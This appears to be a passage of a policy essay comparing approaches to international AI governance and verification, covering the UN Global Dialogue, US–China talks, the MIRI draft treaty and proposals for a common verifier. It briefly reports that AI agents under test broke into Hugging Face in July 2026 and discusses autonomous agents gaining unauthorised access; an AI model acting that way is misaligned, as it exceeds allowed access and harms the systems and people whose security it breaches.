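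The United States let the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue pass without a vote, but less than six months later its representative called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This weakens the argument that including states prevents them from disowning an agreement, since the United States had a seat throughout. Included states may still be more loyal than excluded ones, but this case shows that including a state does not guarantee its support, even for bodies that cannot bind it.

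### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safety, human rights, gaps in capacity and the compatibility of different countries' rules. All 193 member states could attend the first session, on 6–7 July 2026, and 163 sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports the figure of 163 from the Co-Chairs' Summary.

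Even attendance costs money, and the resolution relies on voluntary contributions to help delegates from developing countries travel. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue names four contributors of support for participation, and only one, Slovakia's foreign ministry, is a government body. The UN does not explain the 30 absences, so it is unclear whether cost was a factor.

Accounts of the American role in the Dialogue differ. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) refers to the absence of the United States, but also describes the country as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. According to Brookings, White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke there, so the United States was present, but at working level.

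López and Tammsaar identified four areas of emerging convergence, which are set out in the UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
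- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the United Nations is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to any of these points, and none sets a limit on AI development or a way to check one. They are the co-chairs' own observations, and the states did not negotiate the text, so nobody can hold a government to it.

The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. It has no inspectors, no procedure for receiving declarations about training runs and no way to check whether they are true. The resolution excludes military AI from both bodies' work. Guterres told the delegates that military and civilian AI are not separate in practice, because the same models and chips are already in use on the battlefield. An arms-control agreement with the same exclusion would have an obvious loophole, since a party could move a forbidden training run into a military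 programme.

Some supporters see the Dialogue's main use as connecting other forums. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists "Dialogue of Dialogues" as a 90-minute session for reflecting on the meeting's discussions. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) uses the phrase for a broader proposal to link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Smaller groups of states would develop standards, and the UN would help make them compatible.

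Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks states could achieve this through shared terminology, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in several languages. A company in a small country might then avoid paying for separate certification in every market. Chatham House acknowledges that the approach cannot bind the United States or China.

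### Equal standing without powers

Aneja and Gupta welcome the wider membership but doubt it can change much by itself. The Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms on its agenda years earlier, so Aneja and Gupta see a greater need for action than for more discussion. They want mandatory disclosures from frontier companies and governments, and enforceable red lines. They also want the Dialogue to give weaker governments practical tools, such as procurement standards, that do not depend on the goodwill of powerful states.

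The objection is strong on compliance, because a speaking slot in Geneva does not help a government without technical capacity check whether another country is keeping its promises.

Supporters reply that shared evidence and agreed terms have to come before binding rules. The United Nations says it left out negotiations so that every country can take part equally, without the constraints of formal bargaining. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended a process spanning the first two Dialogues, using the months between them to consolidate areas of agreement. It also warned against reducing the first meeting to two days of scripted national statements.

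The reply is convincing about the definition of terms. Proposals to ban large training runs already differ on what counts as large, and inspectors cannot enforce a limit that the parties define differently. Incident reporting has the same problem. Participants in a Brookings discussion warned that differing methods could undermine comparisons between jurisdictions, and noted that even California and New York had needed to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident.

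But agreed terms do not require universal membership. A few capable states could settle the definitions among themselves and invite others to adopt them. Supporters have to return to the claims about consent, self-serving rules and latecomers to explain why every state should be present when the definitions are settled.

The pace of AI development is another argument against a long preparatory stage. Brookings reports the Scientific Panel's finding that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double about one and a half to two and a half times in the ten months between the first Dialogue and the second. The Panel warned that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to respond.

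The United States objected to two bodies that cannot regulate, so it would probably resist one that could. If the Dialogue were given more power, it might therefore lose the cooperation of the state with nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, has a more demanding task than the first. Under the resolution, its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The president of the General Assembly has appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest member states, as co-chairs. Whatever the governments agree will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only this one further session.

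## The case for starting with the states that can verify

Another approach is to begin with the few states that can build frontier AI or check how others build it, and to admit the rest once the rules are working. Its supporters can accept that AI affects everyone, but they argue that a rule protects people only if it changes what developers do, and that a small group is more likely to agree on such a rule and enforce it.

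### Why begin with a few

A government can restrict only the AI development under its authority. If 150 states without a frontier developer promised not to train a dangerous model, no training run would stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the United States and China as indispensable to any agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

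The leading states can also check one another. In American and Soviet arms control, each side was responsible for verifying the other's conduct. START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, weighing the vehicles that came out and X-raying some of them. Few treaties with wide membership have allowed such intrusive inspections.

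This argument allows for more than two founders. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have companies that make chips or the equipment needed to make them, so a chip registry would need their cooperation even though they do not lead in building AI.

Small groups should also agree faster. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, and all must accept it. The chance that two states both accept is about 90%, but the chance that 193 do is about one in 20,000. Real governments bargain, follow their allies and sometimes decide by majority, so the gap is smaller in practice, but each additional state with a veto still makes agreement harder.

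The remaining argument for starting with fewer states is that every extra government that receives secret material could leak it. Re-running part of a training run exposes a model's weights and code, and satellite evidence can reveal what a satellite is able to see. But a two-party agreement would still give this material to a rival, which is often the government from which a state most wants to keep its secrets. Chatham House judges that China cannot currently accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Having fewer recipients would not remove that objection if the United States were one of them.

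### Breadth and depth

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They warned that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. A larger membership tends to reduce depth when every member has to consent.

Suppose ten states negotiate a cap on training runs. Nine would accept 10²⁵ operations, but the tenth refuses anything below 10²⁷. The strictest cap all ten would accept is therefore 10²⁷, which changes nothing if no developer was planning a larger run. The nine could adopt the stricter cap without the tenth. Chatham House sees the same danger in the United Nations' practice of deciding by consensus, and notes that critics accused the Global Digital Compact of settling for the lowest common denominator.

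Leaving out the tenth state helps only if it is not a major developer. In AI, a narrow agreement most needs the United States and China, which are also among the most reluctant states. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries for now. Many of the willing states are elsewhere, including most of the 20 countries whose leaders called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible UN verification body. An agreement between the two powers could therefore include few states and still require little of them.

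Supporters of wide membership reply that a shallow agreement can deepen later, as has happened in arms control. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those at 150 kilotons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 parties, entered into force in 1970. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, approved a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

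The first of these steps took 11 years and the second 27, which may be too slow for AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. If that continued, a computing limit left unchanged for three years would allow models as capable as those that needed 27 times the limit when it was set. Also, two states agreed the 1974 cap, rather than the whole membership, so it fits the argument for a small group at least as well.

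### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The bilateral version already exists in outline. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the last official dialogue had taken place two years earlier. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

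The channel could be useful after an incident like the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If American agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, Beijing might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened, although Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

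Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not specify which events the channel is for or what each side must report. Specialists interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, many of the intrusions Triolo had in mind would go unreported.

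Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it can only pass on those it knows about. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it is also unclear who would answer the line.

American officials described more ambitious plans in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations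 would begin.

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Centrum.cz. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

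So far, the two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect anything, so none of this is verification. The talks also offer weak support for the claim that small groups move faster. Six months after the Beijing summit, the two governments had not published a definition of an incident. The United Nations took just over ten months to go from a resolution to a meeting of 163 delegations, though on less sensitive subjects.

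Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. The talks still have some value to both countries. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) expect them to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Other governments would gain that insight only if the United States or China shared it.

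### American opposition to global regulation

The American government prefers a bilateral approach partly because it rejects a universal one. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, quotes a longer passage in which he described AI as almost entirely good, with some bad aspects that call for great care, and said his government would not allow such regulation.

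The administration gives two main reasons. The first is that rules could destroy the technology's potential and the wealth it creates. The second is security. Bessent argued that attackers are using Chinese models and that America's best defence is for its own laboratories to stay ahead. A government that believes this will expect a global limit on development to weaken its defences.

Trump does not reject all AI rules. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This is compatible with his other statements if he mainly objects to who makes the rules, and would accept terms he had negotiated with Xi but not terms set by a global body. His remarks do not establish how strict a rule he would accept, even one negotiated with Xi.

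### Pax Silica

A coalition would be larger than a pair but would still choose its members. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology and supply chains, includes India. Chatham House describes the initiative as a "coalition of capabilities" that rests on shared interests in secure supply chains and economic advantage rather than on democratic values. Some analysts, including the AI scholar Anton Leicht, think such interests could eventually hold a coalition together better than shared values do.

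A group of this kind could help keep chip records. But securing the supply of chips is a different aim from limiting how they are used, and China is not a member of Pax Silica. Pax Silica shows that states will form an AI coalition around capability, but it is not evidence that they would let one another inspect their data centres.

### The MIRI draft agreement

A November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues sets out in full what a coalition built on verification might look like. It aims to include every state eventually, since AI development could otherwise move to countries outside the coalition. However, it gives control to an Executive Council that decides by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and each Council member can veto its decisions. The researchers argue that an agreement adapts faster when fewer parties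 have to approve changes.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is at the strict end of the limits in such proposals. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ are allowed under supervision. If a laboratory in Brazil planned a run of 5 × 10²³, Brazil would have to report it beforehand and give the technical body access to all the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would check on site that the laboratory used only approved methods. Both would have to consent in writing before training began, and either could refuse.

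Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each member must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. It must also submit a register of these clusters and update it every 90 days. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, running at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Small unmonitored clusters would therefore be impractical for a forbidden run, unless someone secretly combined them.

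The technical body would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Inspectors would then monitor the chips' use with cameras, power readings and repeated workloads. If these methods could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make training much more efficient. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

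Under Article X, members keep using their own satellites and intelligence services, and may not interfere with those of others. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the Council has to approve it by consensus. The host then has 24 hours to grant access. The United States and China also run their own verification efforts, and the technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Article X gives no other member the same right.

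| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everything the technical body holds | What the Council considers appropriate in a dispute; other material if the Council or technical body shares it |
| Supervised training runs | Both must approve each run, in any member state | Must report their own runs; no say over others' |
| Challenge inspections | Can request one; either can block it | Can request one, and must agree to the inspectors if they are the host or requested the visit |
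| Changes to limits | Each has a veto | No vote, unless they join the Council |
| Research rules | Veto, interviews and auditors | A representative in the technical body's research division |
| Disputes | Decide whether a violation occurred | Can demand an explanation and ask the Council to step in |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | Pay nothing while off the Council |

Other members can therefore raise objections but have little say in decisions. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation must receive an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. If it is still unsatisfied, it can take the matter to the Council, which may order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. A member can also complain that another state has misused "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures up to and including sabotage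 and military strikes against dangerous AI projects. Article XI provides no appeal to another body.

The consensus rule matters most when the suspected state sits on the Council. If Kenya suspected a secret data centre in China, China could block the inspection, and the United States could block one at a site of its own. The draft relies on each power to watch the other by its own means. Kenya would benefit if the two disagreed in public but would have little recourse if they privately agreed to overlook each other's breaches.

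Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They consider the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warn that progress in AI could weaken it. They add that the arms control precedents show that states can accept such provisions but do not show that the provisions would work for AI.

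### Two powers writing the rules

The draft shows what critics of a narrow start fear. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in an Indian newspaper rather than a statement of government policy, accepts that the bilateral channel may prevent miscalculation but argues that it does nothing to verify conduct or include anyone else. It also warns that a dialogue about stability between two powers could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone. The Indian government has argued that governance must not make the gap in capability permanent. The South Centre's demand at the Geneva Dialogue for an equal voice for developing countries also conflicts with a two-member Council.

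The commentary urges India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the definitions and present them to other countries. India has some leverage because the two powers compete for its market. India joined Pax Silica but stayed out of WAICO, a Chinese-led AI organisation, and the September call by national leaders. Smaller countries have less to offer either power and would find it harder to avoid committing to one side.

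Supporters of a narrow start reply that the founders can open an agreement to others on terms fixed in advance. Those terms could state what a newcomer has to do, which votes and data it then receives, and when the members must review the founders' privileges. This would answer much of the objection if the founders bound themselves to it. But they might open the agreement and still keep their privileges, as the founders of the 1963 test ban did. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated that treaty and opened it to all states, but under Article II no amendment can pass without the consent of all three.

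The MIRI draft has a similar gap, since it leaves the conditions for a seat on the Council to negotiation. It does offer ordinary members a clear benefit, because they may buy and run AI chips under supervision, while sales to outsiders are refused by default. The draft itself notes that unequal verification rules could damage the agreement if states saw them as unfair.

Access to chips would also be a convincing reward only if the capable states were willing to provide it. KJZZ reported that when Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi on 20 November 2026, he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

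## The case for one international verifier serving all members

Under the MIRI draft, most members would depend on what a council led by the United States and China chose to tell them. Supporters of a common verifier argue that a government does not need its own engineers who can read training code if it belongs to an international body that employs such engineers and answers to its members.

In the earlier example, an operator declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations under a limit of 10²⁶. A state with no frontier laboratory or evaluation institute could not check that figure on its own, but as a member of a common verifier it could ask for an inspection, read the inspectors' conclusion and vote on the response. Operators would benefit too, because admitting one team instead of one from every suspicious government would expose their secrets to fewer outsiders.

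The case for a single verifier depends on whether it answers to its members in practice. Even if members elect its board, choose its director and approve its budget by equal votes, a few capable states might still supply its experts, evidence and access to data centres.

### The September 2026 Call

The idea has some backing from heads of government. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at the United Nations in New York. Its first 22 signatories were Finland's president and prime minister, Ursula von der Leyen as president of the European Commission, and one leader each from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands,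 Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States and China did not sign. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also lists Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, and The Tribune adds South Korea. Most signatories could not check a foreign training run by themselves, though the Netherlands, home of ASML, and the United Arab Emirates, host of a huge planned data centre, have influence over things a verifier would need.

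The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

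That wording leaves most of the design open. A body could enable verification by employing inspectors, or just by publishing methods for national agencies to use. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a Swiss report on the launch, describes an institution that would carry out checks itself, which is more than the English text promises. The Call contains no budget, timetable or thresholds. It is not binding and does not create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out. The Tribune compared the proposed body to the IAEA, which the signatories did not mention. An earlier campaign for AI red lines went further, urging governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

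Explaining why Singapore, a small state, signed the Call, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the Call and urged states to explore the institution. The Call's broad wording may have made it easier for 20 governments to agree, but it postpones the choices that would determine whether a small state could rely on the result.

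### An agency, a roadmap and a UN system

Two years earlier, Belfield (2024) had set out a fuller design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would test the next generation of models, then set up ways to share data and divide the research. Governments would use the AI summits to agree on common standards. The agency would start monitoring by checking whether companies had published what they had promised, and might later monitor some computing remotely. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

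A separate Secure Chips Agreement would penalize non-compliance. States that make advanced chips, or the equipment for them, would refuse to export large quantities to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that software, unlike uranium, is not physical. Belfield agrees about finished models but notes that training them takes chips, buildings and electricity. He also accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for his plan.

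Belfield's agency would probably not serve every state. He thinks a body of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the United States and China are rivals, China objects to chip export controls and Americans fear Chinese espionage. It would then be a common verifier for one bloc and could not inspect China.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) starts from universal membership. Camelli and de Mooij wrote this roadmap for New York University's Center on International Cooperation with funding from Norway, which later co-launched the Call. The roadmap would bring existing initiatives into one framework with six annexes, to be prepared over the first two Global Dialogues. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency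 requirements.

Such a framework would make test results easier to compare, but it covers evaluation rather than verification and could not show that a developer had declared all its training runs. The timetable also looks optimistic, because governments did not begin negotiating any of the annexes in Geneva.

The plan with the strongest powers over all UN members is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Its writing group came from the Conference and Chinese research institutes, and its contributors included Alibaba, Tencent and universities abroad. The report proposes regular reviews of whether countries keep their commitments, with published results. Companies would have to assess risks in a standard way and share information about model development and the use of computing resources. Binding procedures would settle disputes,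 and treaties under the UN would give some of the duties legal force. The reviews would cover development assistance as well as safety, so reviewers could criticise a capable state for failing to help others. The report is not Chinese government policy, however, and does not commit China to admitting inspectors.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Funding | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 Call | UN member states | To be explored: standards, verification, convening states | None named | None |
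| Belfield's agency | Probably American allies, without China | Standards and monitoring, later inspections; chip exporters impose the penalty | No budget in the five phases | Years or decades |
| Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap | All UN members | Common evaluation framework, disclosure thresholds | Voluntary contributions to the Dialogue | July 2026 to May 2027 |
| World Internet Conference's system | All UN members | Public compliance reviews, information-sharing, binding arbitration | Refers to UN options for voluntary financing of capacity-building | "At the earliest opportunity" |

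A few capable states could still come to control a body with equal votes, depending on how its founders settle five practical matters.

### Hiring and clearing inspectors

Giving members equal votes would not increase the number of people who understand frontier training. Suppose the agency employs 200 inspectors from 100 countries. Almost all of them can count chips and check cameras, but only 20 can read training code, and 15 of those learned to do it at American or Chinese laboratories. Those 20 would decide the hard cases. If they were on loan from a government or company and expected to return to it, they would have a reason not to embarrass it.

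Barring experts from inspecting their own country would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But American experts would then inspect Chinese sites and vice versa, and those are probably the visits each government would least like to allow.

A host can also control inspectors through vetting. If it can reject anyone on security grounds, it can reject the people skilled enough to notice a problem. The agency could limit how many inspectors a host may refuse, hire its staff directly on long contracts and bar them from working for a developer for some years afterwards. To attract staff on those terms, it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

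### Access to raw data

Inspectors need weights and code to re-run samples, but hardly any developer would agree to the check if every member government could see this material. If only the technically capable states could see it, the other members would vote on conclusions they could not question. As a compromise, the agency's own staff could examine the material at the operator's site and take away only an agreed result. Members would have to trust the staff, but they could insist that each report state how the inspectors chose their samples, how many they checked and what the operator refused to show.

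Belfield mentions an alternative that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than monitor individual companies and data centres. Its officials might never need to see a model's weights, because they would mainly check that each country's regulator was enforcing the standards. Much of the evidence about American developers would then come from an American regulator.

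The agency would also need intelligence about hidden sites. Without its own satellites or spies, it would get this mainly from governments that have such resources. If the United States supplied nine of every ten tips, inspectors would spend most of their time investigating American suspicions, even if every tip was accurate and every member had the same vote. Commercial satellite images and a channel for whistleblowers would give the agency some leads of its own, though probably not enough to replace a large intelligence service.

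### Declaring a violation

Inspectors might report that an operator could not account for 720,000 chip-hours, and a board of governments would then decide whether this was a breach. If the board needed consensus, the accused state or a single ally could block a ruling. Under majority voting, 97 of 193 members could rule that there was a breach, but governments without specialists might follow an ally's reading of the report. If the inspectors published the report before the vote, the board would find it harder to suppress.

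Even after a fair vote, the capable states might control the penalty. In Belfield's plan, the agency's finding matters because chip exporters act on it. Losing access to chips would be a serious threat to Kenya or Brazil, but a much weaker one to the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. The Netherlands could in principle stop ASML from supplying chipmaking equipment, but that would mean acting against a close ally and its own largest technology company.

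The Call's "capability thresholds" raise a similar difficulty, because nobody can convene the members until someone announces that a model has crossed one. If only the developer or its government has tested the model, that developer or government decides when the members meet. Camelli and de Mooij warn more generally that smaller states may end up negotiating with companies as well as other governments.

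### Paying for the agency

If the agency relied on voluntary contributions, its largest donors could pay for training courses and leave inspections unfunded. Compulsory contributions based on national income would be steadier, but the richest members would pay the most and could withhold the money during a dispute. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China pay, which spares poorer members the cost but lets either country severely disrupt the agency's work by not paying. Capping any one member's share would reduce this danger, as would a fee on large training runs, although governments would probably have to collect the fee from their own companies.

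The agency would need its own chips to re-run samples of training independently. A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million, which a large membership could afford together. But the American government could refuse to license the chips for export, or attach conditions.

### Blocking an inspection

The inspections Belfield proposes would depend on the consent of the participating states. Under a stricter agreement, a requested inspection could go ahead within 24 hours unless, say, three quarters of the members voted to stop it, and an unexplained refusal would count as a breach.

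A capable state could obstruct the visit even without a formal veto. It could delay visas, claim the building was a military site, or argue about the inspectors' equipment until a training run was over. No international body could force its way into an American or Chinese data centre. The stricter rule would only make the obstruction visible and give the other members agreed grounds for responding.

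### No consent from Washington or Beijing

These design choices would matter little if the states with the largest data centres stayed out. This is the main objection to a common verifier, because neither the United States nor China has accepted outside inspection of model weights and training. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" and Chatham House's judgement that China cannot currently accept such checks suggest that both would stay out. Their absence from the Call is weaker evidence, because signing it would not have obliged them to admit inspectors. Companies may also resist. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

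Those two countries hold most of the world's AI compute, so a verifier without them might have 191 members and still miss most frontier training.

One reply is to inspect the hardware rather than the model. Belfield suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring features, without seeing any weights or code. If an operator had tampered with 1% of its racks, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. He also describes a remote check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a chip that should be free to answer. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run.

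This would remove much of the objection about secrets, but not the weaknesses of current chip security or the problem of hidden data centres.

Governments might also accept regional verifiers more readily, since they could prefer inspectors from friendly neighbours to a team that included a rival's experts. Camelli and de Mooij propose regional hubs for building capacity, with shared access to compute, and these hubs could train some of the verifiers' staff. But regional inspection would suit Europe or the Gulf better than the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States would dominate any North American body, and China's neighbours include American allies such as Japan and South Korea.

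Incident reporting would require the least from both powers. The two have already announced a channel for it, and a government can describe an incident without handing over a model. Other governments began work on a wider system at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), refers to the September Call and lists incident reporting and verification among the matters needing urgent results. The signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and notification of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

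The American Treasury Secretary attended, but his government did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments that did: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading American developers, the system could receive some reports from the United States without its government's signature. However, BetaKit noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

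Incident reports are easier to check than declarations about training, because the victim and the party responsible can often both report what happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, a common body could have compared that company's account with OpenAI's. A secret training run that has not yet harmed anyone has no victim to report it. A reporting system might therefore work well for years without bringing governments any closer to accepting inspections.

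Belfield finds the slow growth of nuclear inspection encouraging. The IAEA's early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which the companies can carry on as before. According to cash.ch, he wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. That could restrain developers sooner, but governments such as Kenya's or Uruguay's would still depend on the EU and the United States to tell them what the developers had done.

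## The case that membership means little without national expertise

Supporters of the remaining position put national expertise ahead of both membership and a common verifier. They argue that a government without its own specialists can make little use of its rights under an agreement, because it depends on others to tell it what to propose, what to accept and whom to believe. António Guterres made a similar point at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, warning that many countries lack the expertise and resources to assess AI systems or protect their citizens from them, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

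Unequal expertise is not enough to prove that membership means little without national expertise. States with few AI specialists also tend to be poor, with small markets and no large AI companies, and any of these could explain why they have little influence.

### How a government loses influence

A lack of expertise can hurt a country before negotiations open, because its government can only put a problem on the agenda if it knows about it. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money. Safeguards designed around other countries' habits may miss it. If no official in the region is measuring such fraud, delegates from elsewhere are unlikely to raise it.

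Drafting takes more specialised knowledge. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, stops, and later trains the same model with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, yet neither run broke the limit. A delegate who knows that developers often continue training existing models would ask for a limit on each model's total, while one who does not know this might vote for the text in the belief that it bans any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

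National laws can have similar gaps. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines a Nigerian bill that calls for risk assessment but does not sort AI systems into levels of risk, and concludes that the bill lacks the technical specifications needed to deal with basic questions of development and use. A shortage of experts may have caused this, but weak bills also have political causes. The paper compares the bill with the European Union's AI Act, which is not the only possible model. The African Union's 2024 strategy, which drew on dozens of experts from the continent, deliberately groups risks differently and includes environmental damage and threats to African values.

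Once a rule exists, officials have to judge what developers tell them. A company might report that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so the figure could be accurate for English and much too high for Amharic. It also concluded that testers need to examine the whole system in use, including its tools, setting and users. An official who knew these findings would ask which languages the company had tested and whether the model could browse the internet during the test.

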